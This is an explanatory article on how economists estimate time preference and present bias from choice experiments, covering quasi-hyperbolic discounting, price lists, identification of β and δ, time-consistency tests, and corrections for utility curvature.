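# Estimating time preference and present bias in choice experiments: identification, confounds and robustness checks

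## Discount rates, present bias and choice experiments

Time preference is the weight a person gives to well-being now compared with well-being later. Economists and psychologists estimate it with choice experiments. They ask people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, repeat the question with other amounts and dates, and infer the weights on different dates that would produce those choices. They usually estimate a discount factor, which measures steady impatience over any stretch of time, and a present-bias parameter, which measures the extra weight given to immediate rewards. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to the 1980s, when nearly all economists accepted a single model of choice over time and experimenters began to test it. Money was the convenient reward, and it still is. Of the 222 publications found in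 the paper's 2014 literature search, more than 60% used choices between dated payments.

### A preference reversal

A person might prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow but, when asked on the same day, also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, use these amounts to illustrate a type of preference reversal that experimenters have found in people and in pigeons. Both choices offer ten dollars more for waiting an extra day, and they differ only in how far away the two dates are.

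The standard model of choice over time, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, is exponential discounting: the value of a reward falls by the same proportion with every period of delay. The discount factor, δ, is the weight on a reward one period later relative to a reward one period earlier. If δ is 0.98, a reward one period away counts for 98% of its immediate value, a reward two periods away for 0.98² or about 96%, and so on. The discount rate is the same impatience expressed as an interest rate, (1/δ) − 1, which for a δ of 0.98 is 2.04% per period. (Cohen and colleagues define it as −ln δ, which gives 2.02%. For small rates the choice hardly matters.)

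Exponential discounting cannot produce the reversal. Let u(100) and u(110) be the values the person places on having each sum. Choosing $100 now over $110 tomorrow requires u(100) > δu(110). Choosing $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 requires δ³¹u(110) > δ³⁰u(100), and dividing both sides by δ³⁰ gives δu(110) > u(100). This contradicts the first inequality for any δ and any u, as long as u is the same in a month as it is today. The reversal violates stationarity, the property that postponing two dated rewards equally does not change how a person ranks them on a given day.

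Even the first choice is hard to reconcile with the exponential model. If the person values money in proportion to its amount, turning down the $110 implies a δ below 100/110, or about 0.909 per day, which compounds to a weight of less than a trillionth over a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, make the same point with a much milder case. An exponential discounter who cares just 1% more about today's well-being than tomorrow's would give well-being a year from now a weight of 0.026. Nobody is that impatient about next year, so O'Donoghue and Rabin take any noticeable impatience over a day or a week as evidence against exponential discounting. Their argument is about well-being, though, and applies to dollars only if people treat a payment on a given date as well-being on that date.

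### The quasi-hyperbolic model

The most common repair adds one parameter. Present bias, β, is an extra weight below 1 on everything that is not immediate, so that the weights on successive periods, starting from now, are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. A β of 1 means no present bias and gives back the exponential model. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.98 the weights over four periods are these:

| Period | Exponential, δ = 0.98 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.9, δ = 0.98 | Quasi-hyperbolic weight relative to the period before |
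| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (now) | 1.000 | 1.000 | n/a |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.864 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.847 | 0.980 |

All of β's effect falls on the first step. Between now and the next period the person discounts at 13.4%, and between any two later neighbouring periods at 2.04%. That is enough for the reversal. If a period is a day and the person values money in proportion, $110 tomorrow is worth $97.02 today, less than the $100 on offer, while a month ahead the comparison is $107.80 against $100. (A δ of 0.98 per day would still be absurd over a year. For a model in days δ has to be very close to 1, and then any β below about 0.909 does the job. For a model in months, 0.98 is quite ordinary: it compounds to 0.78 over a year.)

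Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, first used the formula for the weight that one generation gives to the well-being of its descendants. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied the same weights to a single person's future and named them "quasi-hyperbolic". The term "present-biased preferences" comes from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which illustrates it with a chore. In February, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off. If δ is close to 1 and every hour is equally unpleasant, a person postpones it when β is below 7/8.

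The chore example involves an actual change of mind, while both answers in the $100 example come from the same day. The change of mind violates what economists call time consistency, which means that the ranking of two rewards with fixed calendar dates does not change as those dates approach. Frederick and colleagues note that researchers tend to assume that a person who now prefers $110 in 31 days would switch to the $100 once thirty days had passed. This follows from the same-day answers only if the person still discounts in the same way a month later.

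Present bias matters in practice because it causes such changes of mind. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) works through the case of exercise. Suppose an hour at the gym causes 95 units of discomfort immediately and brings 100 units of health benefits later, with β = 0.9 and δ = 1. Going today is worth −95 + 0.9 × 100 = −5, so the person stays home. From today's point of view, going tomorrow is worth 0.9 × (100 − 95) = 4.5, so they plan to go then. When tomorrow comes, however, going is again worth −5. A sophisticated person foresees this and may pay for a commitment, such as a deposit they lose if they skip the gym. A naive person expects to follow the plan and sees no need for a commitment, while a partly naive person expects some present bias but underestimates it.

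True hyperbolic discounting differs from the quasi-hyperbolic model, though economists often use the name loosely for both. It came from psychologists' research on animals, and in its simplest form it gives a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. The discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows, whereas in the quasi-hyperbolic model it falls once and then stays constant. With k = 0.15 per day and money again valued in proportion to its amount, a person choosing between $100 and $110 a day later also shows the reversal, but switches to the $110 only once the earlier payment is four days away. A quasi-hyperbolic person whose period is a day switches as soon as neither payment is immediate.

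There is little evidence on which shape of discount function is right. In Richard Thaler's 1981 study, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. Frederick and colleagues calculate that these answers imply an annual discount rate of 345% for the first month, 100% for the rest of the first year and 7.7% for the next nine years, so the rate keeps falling well past the present. Across the studies they reviewed, however, the correlation between the estimated discount factor and the time horizon was positive overall but practically zero without the studies with horizons of a year or less. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that economists adopted the β-δ model largely because its mathematics is easy, and that few studies compare the functional forms directly. They still think it describes behavior better, because in their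 view nearly all of the departure from exponential discounting concerns the present moment.

### The price list

Thaler asked people to name an amount. A more common design is the price list, a table of choices between a fixed reward at one date and a varying reward at another. Using amounts from an example by Cohen and colleagues, with a fourth row added, a subject might see the first three columns of the following table and mark one option in each row:

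| Row | Option A | Option B | Return for waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 today | $11 tomorrow | 10% |
| 2 | $10 today | $12 tomorrow | 20% |
| 3 | $10 today | $13 tomorrow | 30% |
| 4 | $10 today | $14 tomorrow | 40% |

Someone who takes the $10 in rows 1 and 2 and waits in rows 3 and 4 has switched at row 3, so they are indifferent between $10 today and some amount between $12 and $13 tomorrow. The required rate of return is the percentage gain at the point of indifference, here between 20% and 30% for one day. Smaller steps between rows narrow this range. Cohen and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio of the two amounts instead of the simple percentage, and the two measures differ noticeably when the gain is large. Indifference between $20 today and $30 in a week is a return of 50% as a simple percentage and 40.5% with the logarithm.

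The experimenter usually draws one row at random at the end and pays whatever the subject chose in it, on the date stated. Because any row might be drawn, subjects do best to answer each one truthfully. Paying for every row would cost more and let money from early choices influence later ones. Strictly, the random draw works only for people who obey one of the axioms of expected utility theory, but experiments that tested for the resulting distortion have mostly found little.

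Choices reveal a required rate of return, but converting it into β and δ takes further assumptions about how people value and spend the money. The researcher also needs a second list in which neither payment is immediate, because if a subject requires 25% to wait from today until tomorrow, a low δ and a low β explain it equally well. In *Charging Myopically Ahead*, Meier and Sprenger give the example of a person who is indifferent between $65 today and $80 in one month, and between $75 in six months and $80 in seven. They calculate a β of 0.86 and a monthly δ of 0.94 for this person.

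### Uses of the estimates

Much of the interest in β comes from household debt. In *Sticking to Your Plan*, Kuchler and Pagel report that the average American household that carries a credit card balance rolls over almost $13,000 a month, typically at annual interest well above 10%. An exponential discounter patient enough to save for retirement would not borrow on those terms for long, but a present-biased person might well do both. In 2017 Laibson and three co-authors fitted a life-cycle model to data on households' wealth and borrowing, and estimated a yearly δ of 0.96 and a β of 0.50.

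Experiments can test the explanation person by person. Meier and Sprenger (2010), in *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing*, ran paid choice experiments in the field and matched the results to the subjects' credit reports and tax returns. People with measured present bias were more likely to have credit card debt and had more of it. A shortage of cash could lead someone both to take the early payment and to carry a balance, but the relationship held after Meier and Sprenger controlled for income, demographics and credit constraints. Still, a β from an experiment is a weak guide to what any one person will do. Cohen and colleagues find that measures of time preference and self-control almost always explain less than 5% of the variation between people in real-world behaviour of this kind.

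Estimates of β also matter for designing commitment devices, which restrict a person's own later options. In a study in the rural Philippines by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, about a quarter of subjects were willing to put savings into an account that locked the money up and paid no more interest than an ordinary one. Laibson suggests that pensions and houses serve the same purpose for American households, which held more than two-thirds of their domestic assets in illiquid form in 1994. But O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in their 2015 review that illiquid assets usually pay better than liquid ones, so people who don't want to restrict themselves would hold them too.

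If people's preferences change as a date approaches, an economist assessing how a policy affects their welfare has to decide which preferences to count. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for the long-run view, which sets β to 1 and treats present bias as a mistake. Others have proposed a stricter test, under which a change is an improvement only if the person would approve of it at every date. The two criteria often agree. On the long-run view, a low β is a reason to tax cigarettes or to enrol workers in a pension by default.

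These inferences fail if the estimated β measures something other than present bias. A subject with no present bias and a δ of almost 1 might think there is a one-in-ten chance that the experimenter will never send a payment promised for later. To this subject, $110 tomorrow is worth $99, so they take $100 today. When the choice is between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, the doubt applies equally to both payments, so they choose the $110. The fitted β is 0.9, the same as for a present-biased person who trusted the experimenter. But as Ericson and Laibson observe, people who discount the future because of such risks have no self-control problem and no reason to value commitment. They would not want a locked savings account, and a tax meant to correct present bias would only make them poorer. There is also no reason for doubts about a particular experimenter to predict how much someone borrows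 on a credit card.

### Confounds and robustness checks

Participants' doubt about payment is a confound, meaning a factor other than time preference that affects their choices and therefore the estimate. There are many possible confounds, and some economists, including O'Donoghue and Rabin, doubt that choices over money alone can reveal time preference at all. Researchers usually respond to a suspected confound with a robustness check, in which they estimate the parameter again with a different design, sample or model to see whether the result holds. The check is informative only if the true parameter and the suspected confound predict different results.

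A check on Thaler's result can easily fail this test. All of his intervals began in the present, so the longer ones also reached further into the future. The falling rates might mean that people are less impatient about distant dates. They might also reflect what Daniel Read named subadditive discounting, in which people discount less per month over one long interval than over the same interval cut into pieces, wherever it lies. Repeating the question with more subjects, or with delays of two and five years, would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict lower rates over longer delays. In 2001 Read elicited discount rates for a 24-month interval and for the three eight-month intervals that make it up. The shorter intervals differ only in when they start, so if impatience falls with distance, the rate should drop from the first to the last. Frederick and colleagues report that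 the three rates were about equal, and that compounding them gave more discounting than subjects applied to the 24 months as a whole, as subadditive but not hyperbolic discounting predicts.

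## How paired choices identify the two parameters

Suppose a person is indifferent between $40 today and $50 in one month and, on the same day, between $44 in one month and $50 in two months. If they value money in proportion to its amount, each answer gives an equation in the quasi-hyperbolic model. Today has a weight of 1 and next month a weight of βδ, so 40 = βδ × 50 and βδ = 0.80. In the second pair, the weights are βδ and βδ², so βδ × 44 = βδ² × 50. Cancelling βδ leaves δ = 44/50 = 0.88. Dividing 0.80 by 0.88 gives β ≈ 0.91.

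The pair that includes today fixes only the product of the two parameters. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.80 would give the same answer to it, and so would someone with a β of 0.80 and a δ of 1. They differ on the postponed pair, where the exponential discounter would accept $40 in one month instead of $50 in two, and the person with a δ of 1 would hold out for the full $50. So the postponed pair reveals δ, and β is the ratio of the two sooner amounts, 40/44. (All of this takes linear utility for granted. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, 40/50 is too low a figure for βδ.)

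### Front-end delays and the shape of the curve

The postponed pair adds a front-end delay of one month to both payments and leaves the interval between them unchanged. A researcher could instead keep the sooner payment at today and lengthen the interval. The same person would then value $50 in two months at $35.20 today, because βδ² is 0.704. The weight falls from 0.80 at one month to 0.704 at two, and the ratio of the two weights again gives a δ of 0.88, and so a β of 0.91. The logarithm of the weight on a reward t months away is ln β + t ln δ, which is a straight line in t. Extending that line back to a delay of zero gives ln β, which would be zero without present bias, so the line would pass through the origin.

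The methods agree for someone who fits the model exactly, but they rest on different assumptions. The front-end delay comparison assumes that, apart from β, a month of waiting counts the same whether it starts now or in a month. Estimating β from the curve assumes that the monthly discount rate does not depend on the length of the interval, which subadditive discounting violates. Suppose a person applies a weight of 0.80 to any one-month interval and 0.70 to any two-month interval, whenever it starts. This person is indifferent between $40 today and $50 in one month, and between $35 today and $50 in two months, so the curve gives a δ of 0.875 and a β of 0.91. But they are also indifferent between $40 in one month and $50 in two, so the front-end delay comparison gives a β of 1. Random mistakes in answering can also distort the curve.

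Both methods rely on today differing from later dates only in being the present. If participants doubt that they will receive delayed payments, they value every delayed reward less by the same proportion, which lowers the estimated β under both methods. Checking one method against the other therefore cannot detect this confound.

People respond to front-end delays. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, a 1995 article in *Psychological Science*, reports an experiment that held the time between two rewards fixed and varied how far away both were. As both rewards came closer, 34 of the 36 subjects switched from preferring the larger, later one to preferring the smaller, earlier one.

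Experimenters also use front-end delays to make the sooner payment as uncertain and as troublesome to collect as the later one. Halevy (2015) notes in *Time Consistency* that they often postpone every payment in the study by between a day and a week for this reason. The delay removes a confound, but without an immediate payment, βδ cancels from every equation, as it did in the postponed pair, and the data contain no information about β unless "the present" lasts longer than the delay.

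### From switching rows to standard errors

A price list rarely finds the exact point of indifference. If the sooner amounts rise in steps of $2, the researcher might learn only that the person switches between $39 and $41 in the pair that includes today and between $43 and $45 in the postponed one. That puts βδ between 0.78 and 0.82 and δ between 0.86 and 0.90. β is then between 0.87 and 0.95, a range about twice as wide, because the errors in the two lists can go in opposite directions.

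To combine many such ranges, a researcher needs a model of why answers vary. Interval regression assumes that the logarithm of each indifference point equals the model's prediction plus a normally distributed error, and calculates the probability that the indifference point falls between the two rows where the subject switched. A logit model treats each row as a separate choice and sets the probability of taking the sooner payment at 1/(1 + e^(−D/s)), where D is that payment's advantage in discounted value and s measures how erratic the choices are. With the parameters of the example and an s of $2, the person takes $40 today over $50 in one month half the time, $42 today 73% of the time and $44 today 88% of the time. Both methods choose the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The standard errors depend on how sharply that probability drops as the parameters move away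 from these estimates.

Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, a doctoral dissertation, applies several methods to the same data, in a chapter co-authored with Michael Kuhn and Steven Holloway. The subjects were students at the University of Oregon, who chose between tickets in an earlier and a later drawing for $300. Each ticket carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning. The later drawing always offered 242 tickets, while the earlier one offered between 202 and 244 over 22 rows. (Paying in chances of a fixed prize is a way around curved utility.) A subject's discount factor on a list is the number of earlier tickets at the switching point divided by 242. In logarithms it equals the number of weeks between the drawings times ln δ, plus ln β if the earlier drawing is immediate. The estimates below come from the 79 subjects who completed the whole study, with standard errors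 in brackets:

| Method | δ per week | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares on the midpoint of the switching interval | 0.9980 (0.0003) | 0.9711 (0.0032) |
| Interval regression | 0.9979 (0.0003) | 0.9712 (0.0033) |
| Non-linear least squares | 0.9981 (0.0003) | 0.9723 (0.0031) |
| Logit, row by row | 0.9983 (0.0003) | 0.9778 (0.0031) |

The logit treats the 4,345 lists as 95,590 separate choices, but one person's choices are not independent, so the standard errors allow for correlation within each subject. At this δ, a β of 0.97 discounts a delayed payment as much as about 15 more weeks of waiting would.

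The four methods agree closely, so the treatment of the switching row hardly matters. But they all fit the same equation to the same answers, so their agreement is no evidence that the equation is right, and there is reason to doubt it. With a β of 0.971, the discount factor should be about 3% lower when the earlier drawing is immediate than when both drawings are two weeks further off. A regression that measures this gap directly put it at 0.005, or about half a percent. Most of the estimated present bias must therefore come from the shape of the discount curve. Subjects discounted an eight-week delay by about 4%, yet each additional week lowered the discount factor by only about 0.001. A straight line through the origin cannot fit both figures, and β makes up the difference on the lists where the equation includes it. Wiegand also finds that a smoothly curved discount function with two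 parameters fits these data better than the quasi-hyperbolic one.

### Why the product is easier to estimate

Suppose that each indifference point carries an independent error of 5%. If the researcher uses the curve, with $50 after one month and after two, the error in βδ is 5%, because βδ comes from a single answer. The error in δ, a ratio of two answers, is about 7%. β is the square of the one-month weight divided by the two-month weight, so its error is about 11%. A front-end delay reduces the error to 5% in δ and about 7% in β, and leaves it at 5% in βδ. In both designs, an answer that makes δ too high also makes β too low, so the two errors largely offset each other in the product.

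The students' δ has a much smaller standard error than their β because δ is measured per week. Some delays lasted 32 weeks, and over that time an error of 0.0003 per week grows to almost 0.01.

The difficulty is far worse when economists estimate the parameters from everyday decisions. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study models in which people choose repeatedly, foresee their own present bias, and face circumstances that change the future value of an option but not its current value. In the last choice before the final period, only the product βδ matters, so two periods of data cannot separate the parameters however many people the researcher observes. With a third period, β and δ still appear together in almost every term. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with a β of 0.80 and a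 δ of 0.50, and repeated the simulation 100 times. The estimates fell along the curve β = 0.40/δ, so the product was close to its true value but the separate parameters varied widely. When they fitted an exponential model to such data, it returned a discount factor of 0.40, which is the product βδ, and so did not reveal the present bias. They suggest basing the estimation on preference reversals, as experimenters do.

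### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

So far, the person in the example has answered on a single day. Suppose the researcher returns a month later, when the $44 payment would fall due, and asks what immediate amount is as good as $50 a month after that. The researcher can then compare three sooner amounts: $40 for the pair that includes today, $44 for the postponed pair, and the amount the person gives on the return visit.

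- Stationarity means that the two amounts from the first day are equal.
- Time invariance means that the return visit produces the same amount as the original question about today. Preferences stated relative to the present are the same whenever someone asks.
- Time consistency means that the return visit produces the same amount as the postponed pair.

These are three equalities among three numbers, so any two imply the third. Halevy proves this for dated payments in general. Suppose a person is indifferent today between x on one date and y on another. If their preferences are time invariant, then s days from now they will be indifferent between x and y with both payments s days later. If their preferences are also stationary, they will then be indifferent between x and y on the original dates too, which is time consistency. If their preferences are instead time consistent and stationary,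 then s days from now they will still be indifferent between the original payments, and also between the same payments postponed by s days, which is time invariance. If their preferences are time invariant and time consistent, they will be indifferent between the postponed payments s days from now, and so are indifferent between them today, which is stationarity.

Either a failure of stationarity or a failure of time consistency can be mistaken for present bias, but the two coincide only if preferences are time invariant. The table shows four people, each with a later reward of $50. The same-day β is the first amount divided by the second, and the β from revision is the third divided by the second.

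| Person | Today or in 1 month, asked today | In 1 month or in 2, asked today | Same dates, asked in 1 month | Same-day β | β from revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present-biased, time invariant | $40 | $44 | $40 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Stationary, growing less patient | $44 | $44 | $40 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Time consistent, growing less patient | $44 | $40 | $40 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Time consistent, growing more patient | $40 | $44 | $44 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

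The last person looks present-biased on the first day but carries out every plan. Wiegand uses the two people who grow less patient to make the point that the same drift can appear as present bias or as its opposite, depending on which comparison the researcher runs.

### Asking again when the date arrives

Distinguishing these cases requires a study that returns to the same people, and each way of paying them has a problem. If the experimenter pays for both the advance choice and the later one, subjects can spread their money by choosing the early payment once and the late payment once. If the later choice is a surprise, the experimenter comes close to breaking the promise made in the instructions. If the experimenter announces both rounds and picks one at random to pay, subjects might repeat their earlier answer as a hedge.

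Halevy used the random draw in the main experiment, with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They met in weekly tutorials, so collecting a payment required no extra trip and they had reason to believe they would be paid. On the larger-stakes lists, they chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. In week 0 they made this choice for payments in weeks 0 and 1 and for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4 they chose again between weeks 4 and 5, without access to their earlier answers, and a coin toss determined which set of answers counted. The table gives the number of subjects who satisfied each property. The second column allows their switching points to differ by one row, and the third comes from a separate robustness treatment.

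| Property | Main experiment, exact match (117 subjects) | Main experiment, within one row | Robustness treatment, exact match (59 subjects) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 66 (56%) | 80 (68%) | 34 (58%) |
| Time invariant | 53 (45%) | 67 (57%) | 28 (47%) |
| Time consistent | 56 (48%) | 70 (60%) | 25 (42%) |
| All three | 41 (35%) | 56 (48%) | 22 (37%) |

The robustness treatment tests for one confound, hedging. Its subjects did not know that they would face the same choice again, and only the later answer counted, so they had no reason to hedge. If hedging had produced the consistency in the main experiment, that consistency should have largely disappeared in this treatment. Instead, consistency fell from 48% to 42%, about the difference one would expect from a different sample.

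The quasi-hyperbolic model with β below 1 predicts time-invariant preferences and more patience in the postponed pair than in the immediate one. Only 3 of the 117 subjects and 5 of the 59 showed exactly this pattern. In the main experiment, 25 subjects had stationary preferences on the first day but later changed their choices. A conventional same-day test would have classified all 25 as free of present bias.

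Some of these failures are surely noise, since the exact criterion counts a subject who wavers by a dollar between visits as time inconsistent. If noise explained all of them, people would revise in either direction equally often and the averages would not change. The evidence on direction is weak. Of the 61 time-inconsistent subjects, 37 revised toward the immediate payment, which is not significantly more than half. But the average amount subjects asked for to wait a week rose from $103.68 in week 0 to $104.92 when the same question came up in week 4. For the postponed pair, the average was $104.21. With linear utility, these averages imply a β of 1.005 from the first day's answers and 0.993 from the revisions, so the same students appear slightly future biased by the first measure and slightly present biased by the second.

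A shortage of cash could explain part of this. Of the 25 subjects who took every immediate $100 on one of their lists, only 4 made time-invariant choices, and Halevy suggests that they needed money that week. Excluding them raises the time-consistent share to 55%.

With only two visits, researchers cannot tell whether preferences drift steadily or fluctuate, so in the Oregon study Wiegand and two co-authors surveyed their subjects seven times, every two weeks for twelve weeks. Patience declined throughout. Among the 79 subjects who answered every survey, the average discount factor for a two-week wait fell from 0.969 to 0.941. Impatient people dropping out cannot explain this decline, because the average covers the same 79 people each time, and losing impatient people would have made the remaining sample more patient.

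With so many dates, the data allow separate tests of stationarity and time consistency. Within a single survey, making the earlier drawing immediate lowered the discount factor by 0.001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The discount factor differed by a clearly significant 0.006 between choices about the same pair of drawings made two weeks ahead and then on the day. So the subjects were time inconsistent on average with almost no failure of stationarity, like the second person in the table of four. The dissertation attributes 72% of the inconsistency to changes in preferences over time. Wiegand does not take the decline as a general law and thinks it more likely reflects something local to these students and that period, which included their final exams, or an effect of answering the same questions repeatedly. Either would mislead a researcher who surveyed the students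 only twice and attributed the whole revision to β.

### New information and changes of mind

People may also revise a plan because they have learned something. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked subjects to choose a snack a week in advance, and about half picked a healthy one. When the snack arrived, subjects were given an unexpected chance to change their choice, and only about 20% picked a healthy one. Researchers have cited this study ever since as a textbook case of time inconsistency.

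Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, ask what such data can rule out. Their benchmark is a time-consistent person who knows the odds of how they will feel, but not how they will actually feel, and chooses what is best on average. The working-paper version, Strack and Taubinsky (2021), constructs a population of time-consistent people that reproduces the snack data. On 80% of days, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of well-being. On the other 20%, they have overeaten and prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who does not know which kind of day is coming should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one would change their well-being by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 relative to the healthy one. In this population, 38% of people do not know in advance and 62% do. All of the uninformed and a fifth of the informed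 order the healthy snack, which makes about 50%. On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten want it. About 30% of the population therefore switches to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though nobody has present bias.

The construction works because a choice reveals which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Even if only 1% of people stay with the healthy snack, that 1% can represent days on which the healthy snack matters a hundred times as much, which would make the original plan sensible. Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version for single-peaked preferences, where one option is best and the others get worse the further they lie from it on either side. The data then contradict time consistency only if the ranking of some pair of options always reverses between the plan and the revision. They knew of no revision study in which that had happened.

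A preference a hundred times as strong is far-fetched, and a sceptic might accept the theorem and still trust the estimates. But the numbers move a great deal under mild assumptions as well. Consider an experiment in which subjects divide a fixed amount of work between two dates. They plan an even split, and when the first date arrives they do 45% of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Let the cost of doing an amount x be x raised to the power γ, multiplied by how hard work happens to be on that date. Write m for the average logarithm of the ratio of work on the first date to work on the second, here about −0.2. In the published supplement, Strack and Taubinsky derive

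(γ − 1)m = ln β + N,

where N is the average effect of what subjects learn about the relative cost of working on the two dates. The usual regression sets N to zero, which for a γ of 2 gives a β of e^(−0.2), or 0.82. Nothing in the choices reveals N. These are some of the values of β that fit the same data exactly, as Strack and Taubinsky calculate them:

| What subjects learn between plan and revision | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
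| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost on both dates, each an independent draw from one distribution | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only the cost on the second date, having known the first | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only the cost on the first date, which is unrelated to the second | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The cost on the first date, half of which (in logarithms) carries over | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| The cost on the first date, which is magnified by half (in logarithms) on the second | 1.53 | 8.17 |

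The last row is implausible, since hard days do not usually predict even harder ones. The other rows describe ordinary situations and range from extreme present bias to a slight bias toward the future.

How much this matters depends on how often people's circumstances change. If stable present bias drove the revisions, the same people should revise in the same way each time. In a food-delivery experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the correlation between a person's revisions on two occasions was between 0.2 and 0.33, so stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation. Strack and Taubinsky put the figure at 2% at most for an effort experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. Careless answers would also lower these correlations, so not all of the remaining variation comes from changes in circumstances. Data on whether subjects take up a commitment device can narrow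 the range of possible values for β but cannot identify a single value.

Asking subjects to price the options does work, because the average price gives full weight to the rare days when they have strong feelings. Suppose the experimenter asks, both a week ahead and on the day, how much money a person would give up at some later date to get the snack they prefer. A week ahead, the person would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 0.8 probability that they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack and a 0.2 probability that they would pay $5 for the healthy one, so on average the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them. For a time-consistent person, this average would equal the $1 they named in advance, however much they learned in between.

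Augenblick and Rabin applied this approach to work by asking people how much they would need to be paid later for doing it. A quasi-hyperbolic person deciding in advance multiplies both the effort and the payment by β, so β has no effect on the wage they ask for. On the day, the effort is immediate and only the payment is multiplied by β, so they ask for 1/β times as much on average. If the average wage is $9 in advance and $10 on the day, β is 0.9.

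Because the method uses the later money as a yardstick, subjects must learn nothing between the two occasions that changes what that money is worth to them, and its value must not depend on how hungry or busy they are. These assumptions are reasonable for a few dollars paid well after the work is done. They are much less reasonable when the options are themselves large sums of money on two dates, because someone whose car breaks down between the occasions may value an extra dollar more on both dates.

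## Separating impatience from the curvature of utility

In the running example, a person is indifferent between $40 today and $50 in one month. Fifty dollars is 25% more money than forty. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, it is less than 25% better, so the person needs less impatience to be indifferent than the linear calculation implies. Suppose the value of x dollars is x^0.8. Then $50 is worth 1.25^0.8, or 1.195, times as much as $40, and βδ is 0.84, not 0.80. The postponed pair, $44 against $50, gives a δ of 0.88^0.8 = 0.90, and β becomes (40/44)^0.8 = 0.93. For a general utility function x^α, a lower exponent α means more curvature:

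| α | βδ | δ | Monthly discount rate | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (linear) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 13.6% | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 10.8% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 6.6% | 0.95 |

The exponent α multiplies the logarithm of every weight. Assuming linear utility when utility is concave therefore overstates both kinds of discounting. In this setting, however, the assumption cannot create present bias, because someone who asks for the same sooner amount in both pairs has a β of 1 for every α.

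### Money from outside the experiment

The calculation treats the experimental payment as the only money the person has. If the person also has background consumption of B dollars on a date, an extra x dollars is worth (B + x)^α − B^α. When B is the same on every date, curvature still cannot create present bias, and it may have very little effect on the estimates. With α = 0.8 and $100 of other spending on each date, utility is nearly linear between $100 and $150, and β is 0.91, the same as under linear utility.

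If B differs between dates, curvature can make someone without present bias appear present-biased. For example, someone with a β of 1, a monthly δ of 0.88 and an α of 0.8, who has $56 to spend today and $100 on each later date, values an extra dollar more today than next month. This person is indifferent between $40 today and $50 in one month, and between $44 in one month and $50 in two. The present-biased person in the example gives the same answers. Estimating α doesn't fix this unless the researcher also knows how much the person has to spend on each date.

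Researchers rarely know B, and it isn't obvious what it should be. Cohen and colleagues point out that only people who cannot borrow or save, or who are completely short-sighted, would spend a whole payment on the day it arrives. If people spread a $50 payment over a lifetime, it adds almost nothing to consumption on any date, so almost no correction for curvature is needed. But then it is also unclear what their choices reveal about time preference.

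### Curvature from lotteries

Researchers can estimate α from choices between gambles, because under expected utility theory the same curvature that makes extra dollars less valuable also makes people dislike risk. They usually use a list of ten choices between two lotteries, designed by Holt and Laury. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) gave students a version in which the safer lottery paid $10.39 or $8.31 and the riskier one paid $20 or $0.52. In each row, both lotteries had the same chance of paying the larger prize, which rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone with linear utility switches to the riskier lottery in row 5, while someone with an α of 0.55 and no background consumption switches in row 7.

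In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) gave a sample of Danish adults lists of both risk and time choices and estimated all the parameters jointly by maximum likelihood. They set background consumption at 118 kroner (about $25), the average daily consumption in Denmark in 2003. The estimated annual discount rate was 25.1% with linear utility, but 10.1% with concave utility (α = 0.259), which is much closer to the interest rates people pay and receive.

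Andreoni and colleagues found a similar drop among 58 students at the University of California, San Diego. The students' annual discount rate was 102.2% with linear utility and 47.2% with the α of 0.549 estimated from the lotteries. Because this model has no background consumption, the correction depends only on α and not on the time choices. The logarithm of 2.022 is 0.704, and multiplying it by 0.549 gives 0.387, which is the logarithm of 1.472.

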